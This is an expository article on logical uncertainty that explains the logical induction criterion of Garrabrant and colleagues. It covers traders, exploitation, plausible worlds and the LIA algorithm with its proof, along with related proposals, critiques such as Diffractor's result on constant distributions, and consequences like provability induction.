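Eells suggests requiring a reasoner to recognise logical facts up to some level of complexity, or treating rationality as a matter of degree that depends on how much complexity the reasoner can handle. He leaves the measure of complexity for others to develop.

In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman requires a reasoner's probabilities to respect only the proofs it can carry out using sentences from a finite stock. A program can find all the logical relations that these proofs establish, and so can an outsider who knows what the stock contains. But if every proof that A and B conflict uses a sentence outside the stock, the reasoner may give both a probability of 100%.

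Pettigrew considers what further thinking is worth, using Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. A reasoner with unlimited computing power therefore has no excuse for ignorance, and Pettigrew accepts that such a reasoner must be logically omniscient. For anyone else, the benefit of thinking further has to justify the computation. A reasoner with $90 at stake on whether 1,000,003 is prime should probably test it with a thousand divisions, but no bet is worth computing the digit of pi at position 10^100.

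This gives Savage much of what he wanted, but the reasoner has to estimate the value of thinking from its current probabilities. If it is already 100% sure that the program prints 0 on input 7, it expects to gain nothing by checking, even if the program actually prints something else.

### Measuring how incoherent a set of prices is

Another way to relax the standard is to allow slight incoherence. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane measure incoherence by how much a bookmaker is guaranteed to win, relative to the size of the bets. Suppose a reasoner prices A and B, the two incompatible outputs, at 60 cents each. A bookmaker can sell it one share in each for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, a sure profit of at least 20 cents. The score is 10% if we divide 20 cents by the shares' $2 face value, or about 17% if we divide it by the $1.20 the reasoner could lose. If the reasoner prices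 both at $1, the score is 50% either way.

The philosopher Julia Staffel has also studied measures based on how far the probabilities are from the nearest coherent ones. The reasoner with 60-cent prices can become coherent by lowering each price to 50 cents, a total change of 20 cents. The reasoner with $1 prices needs a total change of $1.

These measures separate small mistakes from gross ones, but someone still has to decide which logical facts count. If every theorem counts, a reasoner can score better without reasoning better. Suppose an uncomputed digit of pi is a 7. A sensible reasoner that gives each digit 10% would have to raise one price by 90 cents and lower nine by 10 cents each, for a total of $1.80. A reasoner that is certain, for no reason, that the digit is a 9 would have to change its prices by $2, which is only slightly worse. One that is certain, for no reason, that it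 is a 7 gets a perfect score. Squaring the changes widens the gap between the first two (0.9 against 2), but the lucky guess still scores best.

If the measure counts only what the reasoner has worked out, the sensible reasoner gets a perfect score. But so does a reasoner that assigns 100% probability to each of the two outputs because it hasn't noticed that they conflict.

### Programs that become coherent in the limit

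Computer scientists have also constructed probabilities that a program can approach by running for longer. Abram Demski's 2012 logical prior builds a random collection of sentences by drawing them one at a time, favouring short ones, and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the collection. Like the complete collections described earlier, these probabilities are only limit computable.

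In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a more practical method, which relaxes the laws of probability so that a bounded reasoner can satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues group it with Hacking's proposal because both allow a reasoner to consider A more likely than B, even though A implies B, until it has proved the implication.

A program can meet the requirement of coherence in the limit. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the requirement allows a reasoner to assign 100% probability to both "the program prints 0 on input 7" and "the program prints 1 on input 7" until it runs the program. Also, no finite record of a reasoner's probabilities can show that it violates the requirement.

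*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Benja Fallenstein and others, 2016) adds a requirement that applies even before the reasoner can tell which sentences are true. Suppose a program can efficiently list groups of three sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each group is true. For example, the three sentences in the nth group might be that the slow program prints 0 on input n, that it prints 1, and that it prints 2. The sum of the reasoner's probabilities for the nth group on day n must approach 100% as n grows, even if the slow program takes far too long to finish. A reasoner therefore can't go on giving 100% to two outputs for each new input. The paper describes an algorithm that meets this requirement. However, the requirement sets no deadline for any particular group, and it includes no rule about frequencies that would lead a reasoner to give 10% to an uncomputed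 digit of pi.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) argue that relaxing the laws until a proof arrives leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Their solution is to limit the bookmaker's computing time, whereas de Finetti's bookmaker may use any theorem and Hacking's may use only what the reasoner already knows. A bookmaker with limited computing time could notice that the slow program has never printed a 9, or that about a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s, and bet on those patterns long before anyone has a proof.

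## The logical induction criterion, term by term

The rules for a bookmaker with limited computing time must specify how much time to allow and what a bet is worth if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues address both problems with one definition. A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. They call such a market a logical inductor.

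### The deductive process and the market

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws a sentence. It represents slow, reliable proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In their standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but one whose shortest proof has a million characters does not appear until day one million.

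A market is a sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, one for each day, that some program can compute. On day n, the reasoner gives every sentence A a price P_n(A), which is a fraction between 0 and 1. The reasoner will buy or sell shares in A at that price, and each share pays $1 if A is true.

We can picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Each cell holds the sentence's price on that day, which records what the reasoner believes then, as distinct from what it could work out with more effort. Most people know that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but if the sum is a long string of 1s, they have to count. A reasoner who notices that only the number of 1s matters can fill in many of these rows at once.

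### Orders and traders

Suppose that a share in A costs 40 cents today and a share in B costs 30 cents. A trader who buys three shares in A and sells two in B pays 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. We can write the whole trade as

−0.60 + 3A − 2B.

The first number, the cash term, is the money that changed hands. Replacing each letter with 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false gives the trade's value. The trade is worth $2.40 if A is true and B is false, and −$2.60 if B is true and A is false. At the market's prices, every trade is worth zero.

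A trading strategy for day n is an order in which formulas take the place of fixed numbers of shares:

T_n = c + x_1·A_1 + … + x_k·A_k, where c = −(x_1·P_n(A_1) + … + x_k·P_n(A_k)).

Each x is a formula that turns the prices up to and including day n into a number of shares, where a negative number means a sale. The formulas can use addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by any number that is at least 1. These operations are continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the number of shares.

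In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' strategies, the trader compares the price of A with the price of "not not A", which should be the same. The trader buys the cheaper sentence and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares equals the gap between the prices, so the order shrinks to zero as the gap closes. If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 46 cents, the trader buys 0.06 shares of A and sells 0.06 shares of "not not A". The payoffs cancel out whether A is true or false, and the trader keeps 0.06 × 6 cents, or about a third of a cent.

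A trader is an endless sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program only has to write the formulas, not compute the market's prices, which may take far longer.

### Plausible worlds and exploitation

A trader may hold most of its shares in unsettled sentences, so the definition needs a way to value those shares. Like Pettigrew, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds that mark each sentence as true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives and marks as true everything the deductive process has published by then. For example, a plausible world that marks both A and B as true must also mark the sentence "A and B" as true. It can mark "1,000,003 is prime" as false until the process publishes enough to rule that out.

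Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. The definition includes them because a program can check whether the truth values assigned to any finite list of sentences respect the logical connectives, but no program can determine in general whether a list is consistent with the axioms.

Each plausible world W gives the trader a net worth on day n. To find it, add up all the trades so far, including the cash, and count each share as $1 if W marks its sentence as true and $0 otherwise. Now collect the numbers

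W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n)

for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n. The trader exploits the market if this collection has a lower bound but no upper bound.

In other words, the trader never owes more than some fixed sum, perhaps $100, on any day in any plausible world. But for every sum, however large, the trader is worth more than that on some day in some plausible world.

### A theorem that costs 50 cents for ever

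Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process publishes the sentence on day 10. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds.

| Day | Shares held | Total spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
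| 10 | 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The trader exploits the market because it is never more than $4.50 down and its net worth grows without limit. If the reasoner had to pay $1 on every share as soon as the process published the sentence, then from day 10 on it would take in 50 cents and pay out $1 every day.

### A profit on two sentences that nobody can settle

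Imagining payouts like this doesn't cover every case. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither prove nor refute either sentence on its own. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5.

At first, all four combinations of truth values for A and B are plausible. The trader is worth $15 if both sentences are true, $5 if exactly one is true, and −$5 if neither is. Once the process publishes "A or B", no plausible world has both sentences false, so the trader is worth at least $5 in every plausible world. A trader who can buy the same bundle every day gains at least another $5 each time, and so exploits the market.

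The process will never publish either A or B, so shares in them never pay out. The market mistakenly sells a pair of shares worth at least $1 for 50 cents. If the definition counted only actual payouts, a market could keep making this mistake about independent sentences forever.

### Limited losses and unlimited gains

The floor on losses excludes traders who are merely reckless. Suppose a market sensibly prices each sentence of the form "digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, and a trader buys one share in a new one every day. If the process has settled none of them after 1,000 days, the trader's plausible net worth ranges from −$100, if none of the digits is a 7, to $900, if they all are. The possible loss and the possible gain both keep growing as the trader buys more shares. Without the floor, this trader would count as exploiting the market even though the prices are sensible.

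The floor can be any finite amount, and nobody needs to know it in advance. If the process in the first example had taken a million days to publish "1 + 1 = 2", the trader would still have exploited the market, even though it would have been down by almost $500,000 at one point.

The definition of exploitation also requires a trader's gains to be unbounded, so a market can make some mistakes without being exploited. For every theorem, proved or not, there is an efficient trader that buys it, because the theorem can be written into the trader's program. If a single profit counted as exploitation, the market would have to price every theorem at $1 from the first day, and the reasoner would again have to be logically omniscient.

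### A sentence about its own price

Continuity matters because sentences of arithmetic can describe the market. Let C_n be the sentence "the price of C_n on day n is below 50 cents". Like the sentence about the program Contrary, C_n is always mispriced by at least 50 cents, because a price below 50 cents makes it true and any other price makes it false.

Suppose a trader buys one share in C_n if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. It makes at least 50 cents at any price. It can wait until the process settles C_n before betting on another of these sentences, so it never has more than 50 cents at risk. If the definition allowed this trader, no market over arithmetic could meet the criterion.

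The definition excludes this trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents. A continuous trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and scale its order smoothly in between, trading nothing at 50 cents. Any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must have a price in between at which it does neither, and the market can avoid losing to the trader by setting that price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the continuity requirement to seeing prices with finite precision.

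### Why traders have limited time

A trader with enough computing time can get around the continuity rule. The truth of C_n depends only on the market's price for it, so a trader with time to run the market's program for day n can compute whether C_n is true. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* uses these sentences to show that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor.

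A trader with this much time can run the market's program before writing its strategy. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader writes "buy one share", and otherwise it writes "sell one share". Either order is fixed and doesn't vary with the price, so the strategy is continuous. The trader makes at least 50 cents per trade, just like the discontinuous trader.

No computable market over arithmetic can therefore avoid exploitation by every computable trader. The argument also shows that a market that runs in polynomial time can't meet the criterion, because a polynomial-time trader could run the market's program itself. The reasoner therefore needs more time to compute its prices than the traders need to compute their strategies.

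The choice of polynomial time as the limit matters less. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, by one of the paper's authors, calls it "rather arbitrary" and shows how to turn a market that meets the ordinary criterion into one that withstands exponential-time traders. The construction keeps only certain days of the original market, spaced very far apart, and renumbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Day n of the new market falls so late in the old one that a polynomial-time trader in the old market has time exponential in n to compute its trades.

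### How exploitation differs from a Dutch book

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the classical Dutch book argument to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker version of the same idea, which is mostly accurate.

| | Dutch book | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the bets test | One list of prices | An endless sequence of price lists |
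| Who can place them | Anyone, with knowledge of any theorem | A trader limited to polynomial time and continuous orders |
| What the bettor must achieve | A sure profit of any size | Limited losses in every plausible world and unlimited gains in at least some |

The last row shows one way the criterion is stricter than a ban on Dutch books. A Dutch book has to make money in every possible case, but a trader can exploit a market without being sure of a profit. Suppose the market prices an independent sentence at $0 for ever. A trader who takes a free share every day can't lose anything, and there is always a plausible world in which the sentence is true and all the shares pay. The trader exploits the market, but this isn't a Dutch book because the shares may be worthless. Without this part of the definition, the criterion would allow a reasoner to be completely certain that an independent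 sentence is false.

### Coherent prices that fail

Because of this stricter part, prices that never change can't meet the criterion, even if they are perfectly coherent. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (2018), by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, showed this.

If the axioms place no constraints on an endless row of switches, the first ten could be set in any of 1,024 ways, exactly one of which is right. If the prices are coherent, one share in each of the 1,024 descriptions costs $1 in total, so shares in at least one description cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar each. A dollar buys at least 1,024 shares in that description, and in a plausible world where it is correct, the trader is worth at least $1,023.

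Diffractor's trader works through all descriptions of all lengths. Each day it sells what it holds and spends $1 on the next description. Since prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and is never down more than $1. As the descriptions get longer, the lowest prices among them keep falling, so the trader's maximum plausible net worth is unbounded.

A logical inductor's prices converge, and the limiting prices are coherent. Diffractor's argument shows that a market that used these limiting prices every day would fail the criterion, even though the original market met it. No program could run such a market over arithmetic, because no program can compute coherent prices there. The result is therefore compatible with the claim that a computable market can meet the criterion. But it suggests that the definition of exploitation is too broad, since the trader in the argument counts as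 exploiting the market without ever needing to collect any winnings.

Diffractor suggested two possible repairs:

- A trader's unlimited gains should count only if the worlds in which it makes them have a positive probability between them. The world in which Diffractor's trader does best has probability zero and no finite description.
- The trader's net worth should have to grow towards infinity in some world. Diffractor's trader is worth −$1 on most days, with occasional spikes.

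A reply to the post sketches an argument that the second repair wouldn't save constant prices. A trader could look for sentences such that "A_1 and … and A_n" costs at most 1/2^n dollars for each n, then spend 1/2^n dollars on each of these combinations. It spends less than $1 in total and gets at least one share each time. If all the sentences are true, each share pays $1, so the trader's net worth grows forever. The reply also corrects Diffractor's choice of switches. Diffractor had used statements about the consistency of arithmetic, but one such statement can imply another, which makes some settings impossible. Self-referential sentences avoid this problem.

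Opinions differ on how much this matters. Abram Demski, who devised the 2012 logical prior, called the result puzzling but far from damning in a LessWrong discussion. Another participant still cited it in August 2026 as a reason they had given up on logical induction. Demski prefers a weaker criterion, under which a trader exploits the market only if it actually makes the money. He says a logical inductor's final prices can meet this criterion.

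### One deductive process or all of them

Another possible weakness is that a market meets the criterion only relative to a single deductive process. Suppose two processes both output theorems of arithmetic, but on each day n the first also outputs "switch n is on" and the second outputs "switch n is off".

A market that meets the criterion for the first process must price "switch n is on" at close to $1 on day n, once n is large enough. Otherwise a trader could keep buying such sentences cheaply on the day the process confirms them. The same prices fail the criterion for the second process, because a trader can sell one share a day for nearly $1 and the process shows the same day that the share is worthless.

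The market that passes may have learned the pattern from the published list, or its designer may have written "on" into the program. The criterion depends only on the prices, not on how the program produced them, so a program that never reads the list can be a logical inductor if it has the right answers built in.

The criterion does limit how confidently a market can use such foreknowledge. Suppose a program quickly lists infinitely many false sentences, and the process takes more than n days to refute the nth. If the market already prices them all at $0, a trader can take n free shares in the nth sentence on day n, when there is still a plausible world in which those shares are worth n dollars. The trader exploits the market even though every share turns out to be worth $0, as the market priced it.

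To prevent built-in answers, Demski proposes requiring a method that works for every deductive process. Each day, the method takes in the lists published so far and produces that day's prices, which must meet the criterion whichever process supplied the lists. He thinks logical induction is interesting only if it is universal, and that the paper should therefore have concentrated on this version. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed already works with any deductive process.

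According to Demski, the choice between the original criterion and his weaker one also doesn't matter for the universal version. He recalled a theorem that any method meeting the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, and he credited Sam Eisenstat with doing most of the work to find the proof. If this is right, the only additional markets that meet the weaker criterion are those tailored to a particular deductive process.

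Nobody outside the discussion can check this yet. Demski stated the theorem from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. Elsewhere he summarized it as the claim that the two criteria agree for every computable market, but added that this summary was not quite adequate. When a reader later asked, he said he had not written up the weaker criterion.

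## An algorithm proved to meet the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program, the logical induction algorithm (LIA), and prove that it meets the criterion. LIA has three parts. The budgeter limits what each trader can lose, the trading firm combines the traders' orders into one large order, and the market maker looks for prices at which the combined order makes almost no money.

The algorithm has a big advantage over the traders. Since orders are formulas, it can read them first and set the prices afterwards.

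### A list of every efficient trader

To defend against every efficiently computable trader, the algorithm needs a list of them. Garrabrant and colleagues build this list by pairing every program with every polynomial. The polynomial serves as a time limit, which is needed because no program can determine in general whether another runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm can't select only the fast programs. On day n, the algorithm runs each program it considers for at most as many steps as the value of the paired polynomial at n. If the program prints a valid order in time, the trader places that order. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day.

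Every pair therefore acts as an efficient trader, even if its program would otherwise run forever. Every efficient trader also appears on the list, because some polynomial bounds its running time. Trader number k joins the market on day k, so the algorithm handles only n traders on day n.

### The budgeter

If the algorithm simply added up all the orders, the losses of bad traders could offset the gains of a good one. The budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's total losses to a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader past this limit in a plausible world.

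Suppose a trader with a $5 budget will be $3 down if A is false, and today's order would lose another $4 in that case. The trader can only afford to lose $2 more, so the budgeter halves the whole order. In general, it multiplies the order by

the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of 1 / max(1, today's loss in W ÷ money left in W),

where the money left is b plus the trader's net worth in W before today's trade. The full order would have broken the budget, so the budgeter cancels all the trader's later orders under that budget. A trader that never comes close to losing b dollars trades exactly as it would have without the budgeter.

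A program can carry out these steps because each order mentions only finitely many sentences. It can go through every combination of truth values for them and discard those that conflict with the logical connectives or the published theorems. The scaling factor depends on today's prices, which the algorithm hasn't chosen yet, so the factor is a formula in those prices. The formula uses only the permitted operations, and the scaled order is still continuous.

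### The trading firm

Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good trader will need, so the trading firm includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. It gives the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b), and its total order is

F_n = the sum, over all k and b, of 2^−(k+b) × (trader k's order under budget b).

For example, the copy of trader 3 with a $5 budget has a weight of 1/256, so if it orders 256 shares, the firm orders one on its behalf.

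This sum has infinitely many terms, but the algorithm can write it in a finite form. Traders that haven't joined yet contribute nothing. For each of the others, the algorithm can compute an amount C that is more than the trader could have lost so far at any prices. Budgets above C make no difference, so the algorithm replaces all the copies with budgets above C by a single unrestricted copy with a weight of 2^−(k+C).

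The weights also limit the firm's losses. A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, which costs the firm at most b × 2^−(k+b) dollars. These losses total at most $2 over all k and b.

### The market maker

Suppose that only two traders bet on a sentence A. When the price is p dollars, an optimist buys 0.9 − p shares and a pessimist buys 0.3 − p. If the optimist is trader 1 and the pessimist is trader 2, their copies with $1 budgets have weights of 1/4 and 1/8. The firm's order for A is then

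(0.9 − p)/4 + (0.3 − p)/8 = 0.2625 − 0.375p shares.

This is zero when p = 0.7. At 70 cents, the optimist wants to buy 0.2 shares and the pessimist wants to sell 0.4. After weighting, each order comes to 0.05 shares, so they cancel. If A is true, the firm makes 1.5 cents on the optimist's order and loses 1.5 cents on the pessimist's. If A is false, it loses 3.5 cents on the optimist's and makes 3.5 cents on the pessimist's. The price is the average of the optimist's 90 cents and the pessimist's 30 cents, with the optimist counted twice. Including the copies with larger budgets would double both weights and leave the price the same.

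Sometimes no price makes the orders cancel out. If the firm wants to buy A at every price, the market maker can charge $1, and the firm can't profit because a share never pays more than $1. Likewise, if the firm wants to sell A at every price, the market maker can set the price at $0.

Finding such prices is harder when there are many sentences, because the firm's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. To prove that suitable prices always exist, Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting prices. For each sentence, the rule adds the number of shares the firm orders to the price, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. In the example, it changes 50 cents to 57.5 cents but leaves 70 cents unchanged.

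If the rule leaves every price unchanged, then for each sentence the firm either trades nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it can't make a profit in any world. Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous function that maps a finite-dimensional cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the adjustment rule is continuous because the orders are.

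The theorem does not apply to discontinuous orders. For example, the trader from the previous section buys one share below 50 cents and otherwise sells one. The rule moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, so it always changes the price. If the order instead passes smoothly through zero at 50 cents, the rule leaves that price unchanged.

Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't always lead to the right prices. If the firm orders 3 × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, the right price is still 70 cents, but a market maker that starts at 50 cents moves to $1 and then alternates between 10 cents and $1 forever.

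LIA therefore uses brute force, trying lists of fractions one by one until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The exact solution might involve irrational numbers, but the firm's largest possible gain changes continuously with the prices, so fractions close enough to the exact solution will pass and the search always ends. Sentences that the firm doesn't trade get a price of $0.

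The allowance makes early prices unreliable. On day 2, the firm may gain up to 25 cents. In the example, its largest possible gain at a price of 5 cents is about 23 cents, so the market maker could accept that price. On day 10, the allowance is about a tenth of a cent, so 69 cents is too low, but the market maker can accept 69.5 cents.

### How a published theorem affects prices

The deductive process affects prices only through the budgeter, which uses the list of theorems to determine which worlds are plausible, and the market maker never uses the list.

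Suppose trader 3 buys one share in "1 + 1 = 2" every day, and the process publishes the sentence on day 10. By then the trader may have used up a small budget, but it will have spent less than $10, so its copies with budgets of $10 or more are still trading. From day 10 on, the trader can't lose money on these shares in any plausible world, so the budgeter never interferes with those copies again.

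These copies have a combined weight of 1/4,096, and the firm's allowed gain keeps halving. If nobody else bets on the sentence, the market maker must price it at 99.6 cents or more by day 20. Traders who bet against it by selling for less than $1 lose money in every plausible world. They can hold the price down for a while, but eventually they run out of budget.

### The proof in two steps

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that LIA meets the criterion by assuming that some efficient trader exploits it and deriving a contradiction.

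1. **If any efficient trader exploits the market, so does the firm.** Suppose trader k exploits the market. It joins on day k, so the firm misses its earlier trades, but these are worth only a fixed amount. The trader's losses have a limit, so some budget b is large enough that the budgeter never interferes. The firm's net worth in any plausible world is at least 2^−(k+b) times the net worth of this copy, minus the $2 that all the other copies can lose. The copy's net worth has no upper limit, so neither does the firm's.

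2. **The firm can't exploit the market.** In any world, it gains at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on. Its total gain is always below $1.

These two results contradict each other, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The proof verifies from LIA's design that it meets the criterion, so nobody has to run it against any trader. It covers every efficient trader on every day, including those with strategies nobody has thought of. It also answers the first of the three questions about the criterion by showing that a computable reasoner can meet it.

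The same argument caps each trader's winnings, but the cap can be very high. Suppose trader 3's losses always stay below $5. The firm's net worth stays below $1, so this trader's winnings from day 3 on can't exceed 3 × 256 = $768. For trader 1,000 with the same limit on losses, the cap is about 10^303 dollars. In principle, LIA could lose enormous sums to a trader far down the list before the guarantee had any practical effect.

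The proof depends very little on the choice of polynomial time. In a talk on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Andrew Critch said that Brouwer's theorem lets an algorithm satisfy "a fairly arbitrary set of inexploitability conditions". For example, if the list of traders allows each program exponentially many steps, the same proof covers exponential-time traders. This is more direct than the method in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, which picks out widely spaced days of an ordinary logical inductor, so that day 5 of the new market is day 4,294,967,296 of the old one.

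### The cost of the search

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". If the firm trades ten sentences and the market maker considers only prices in whole cents, there are about 10^20 possible price lists. For each list, the market maker may have to check 1,024 combinations of truth values. A computer that made a billion checks a second would need about 3.6 million years to check every combination for every list.

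Each extra sentence multiplies the number of price lists by 101 and doubles the number of combinations. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the allowed gain halves every day. The budgeter adds more computation, since its formula may need a separate term for each plausible world. Even a simple trader can mention more sentences each day, so the amount of computation keeps growing.

A better search method would help, but no market that runs in polynomial time can meet the criterion, as the previous section explained.

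Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for LIA's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. A designer could reduce each day's computation by letting new traders join less often, but the market would then take longer to learn the patterns those traders exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues expect some such trade-off between speed and learning, and leave it as an open problem. No order would give a computable deadline for learning every theorem.

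### Faster methods and working code

Nobody appears to have published a substantially faster algorithm for the logical induction criterion. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the search for prices by using a different criterion, which applies to choices. For example, an agent might have to choose between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the agent should take the 0.6.

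The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and predicts a reward. Over the long run, the agent's estimates of its own rewards must not be too high on average. The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent estimates, but only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the rewards fall further and further short of the predictions. An agent that faces endless choices like the one above therefore has to learn which option is better, but it may get the first few wrong.

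Oesterheld and colleagues meet this criterion with a first-price auction, in which hypotheses bid for the right to make the agent's choice. If each hypothesis needs about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow very slowly. The agent is therefore only slightly slower than its hypotheses, whereas LIA needs vastly more time than its traders. But the agent only estimates the reward for the option it chooses and doesn't produce a price for every sentence.

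LIA can run on a computer if the list of traders is short enough. A public Python implementation includes the budgeter, the trading firm and the market maker, but the user supplies the traders, because listing all possible programs would make testing impractical. In one demonstration, a trader's order for "Socrates is a man" falls to zero at 80 cents, and the market maker's search returns a price of exactly 4/5.

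Another demonstration shows how much the prices depend on the traders. The user gives the program three true sentences, one at a time, ending with "Socrates is a man". The program still prices that sentence at $0, because the only traders in the demonstration bet on a different sentence. With such a short list of traders, Garrabrant and colleagues' argument shows at most that those traders can't exploit the program. It doesn't show that the program is a logical inductor.

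### Machine-checked proofs

As of December 2026, there appears to be no machine-checked version of LIA or its proof in Lean, Coq or Isabelle, three widely used proof checkers. The theorem rests on a written proof, which together with the construction takes up about nine pages of the paper.

Some of the necessary mathematics is already in Lean. Lyu (2025) announced a proof of Brouwer's theorem in September 2025, based on a combinatorial theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) extends this approach to products of simplices (line segments, triangles, tetrahedra and so on). The market maker's cube is a product of line segments, so this version of the theorem is almost exactly the one LIA requires.

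Researchers have also formalised related theories in Lean. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) includes a proof of a theorem closely related to the Dutch book theorem. In a market with one round of trading and finitely many possible outcomes, nobody can make a riskless profit if and only if some set of positive probabilities accounts for the prices. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formalises game theory for players that can read each other's source code.

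Someone formalising LIA would still have to define traders and plausible worlds in Lean, prove that the list includes every efficient trader, and verify the budgeter's rules and the firm's infinite sum.

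## What follows from meeting the criterion

A reasoner that meets the criterion can't go on making any kind of mistake that an efficient trader could bet against with limited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many consequences of this. In most of the proofs, they suppose that the prices never acquire some good property, then describe a trader that would exploit the market as a result. They list seventeen properties but built only computability and resistance to exploitation into the algorithm. Ten more follow from those two.

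The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent, and they describe what happens eventually or in the limit. They do not constrain the prices on any particular day. A reasoner that priced every sentence at $0 on day 23 could still be a logical inductor.

### Prices that settle down

For every sentence A, the price P_n(A) approaches a limit as n grows. Suppose instead that the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. To keep its orders continuous, it could start buying at 45 cents and finish at 40, then start selling at 55 and finish at 60. It would make at least 10 cents per share on every full swing.

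The trader also has to limit its holdings. If it bought 10 shares on one swing, 100 on the next, 1,000 on the one after, and so on, it would profit from each batch, but there would be no limit to its possible losses. Garrabrant and colleagues' trader never holds more than one share.

The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. If the price of a theorem approached 95 cents, a trader could exploit the market, as it could when "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents.

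A similar trader enforces the addition law. Suppose the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, and the prices of A, B and "A or B" approach 30, 20 and 60 cents. Once the process has published enough to rule out A and B both being true, the trader sells one share in "A or B" and buys one share each in A and B every day. Each day it takes in about 60 cents and pays about 50, and the payoffs of the shares cancel in every plausible world.

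Demski's logical prior is also coherent in the limit, so this property alone does not distinguish logical inductors. The more interesting results concern the prices that logical inductors assign to sentences before they are proved.

### Believing theorems before their proofs

Suppose a program can efficiently list the sentences A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, and all of them are theorems. Then P_n(A_n), the price of the nth sentence on day n, approaches $1 as n grows. If all the sentences are disprovable instead, the price approaches $0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction.

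For the slow program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, let A_n be the sentence "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Even if the deductive process doesn't publish A_n until day 10^n, the reasoner must price A_n above 95 cents by day n for all large enough n. The same holds for any other price below $1.

The argument for this uses a trader that waits for a day n on which A_n costs less than 95 cents. It buys one share and waits for the process to confirm the sentence before looking for another bargain. It never has more than $1 at risk and makes at least 5 cents each time, so if bargains kept appearing forever, its winnings would grow without limit. Checking whether the process has confirmed a sentence may take a long time, so the trader spends a limited number of steps on this each day and treats the share as unsettled until a check succeeds.

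The result extends to more than one sentence a day. The even-numbered sentences form an efficient list of their own, as do the odd-numbered ones, so the reasoner eventually learns to believe at least two new sentences a day. The same argument works for three or ten. Another theorem shows that the lowest price A_n ever has from day n onwards also approaches $1, so the reasoner doesn't forget what it has learned.

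Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without proofs, and the reasoner to his colleague G. H. Hardy. After checking enough of Ramanujan's formulas, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

Provability induction also applies to the consistency of the axioms. The day-n price of "the axioms yield no proof of a contradiction with Ack(n,n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows, although nobody could search all those proofs. A program that trusted every set of axioms until it found a contradiction would do equally well on these claims. But given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent sets of axioms, a logical inductor also learns to price "the nth set is inconsistent" at nearly $1 by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is enormously long.

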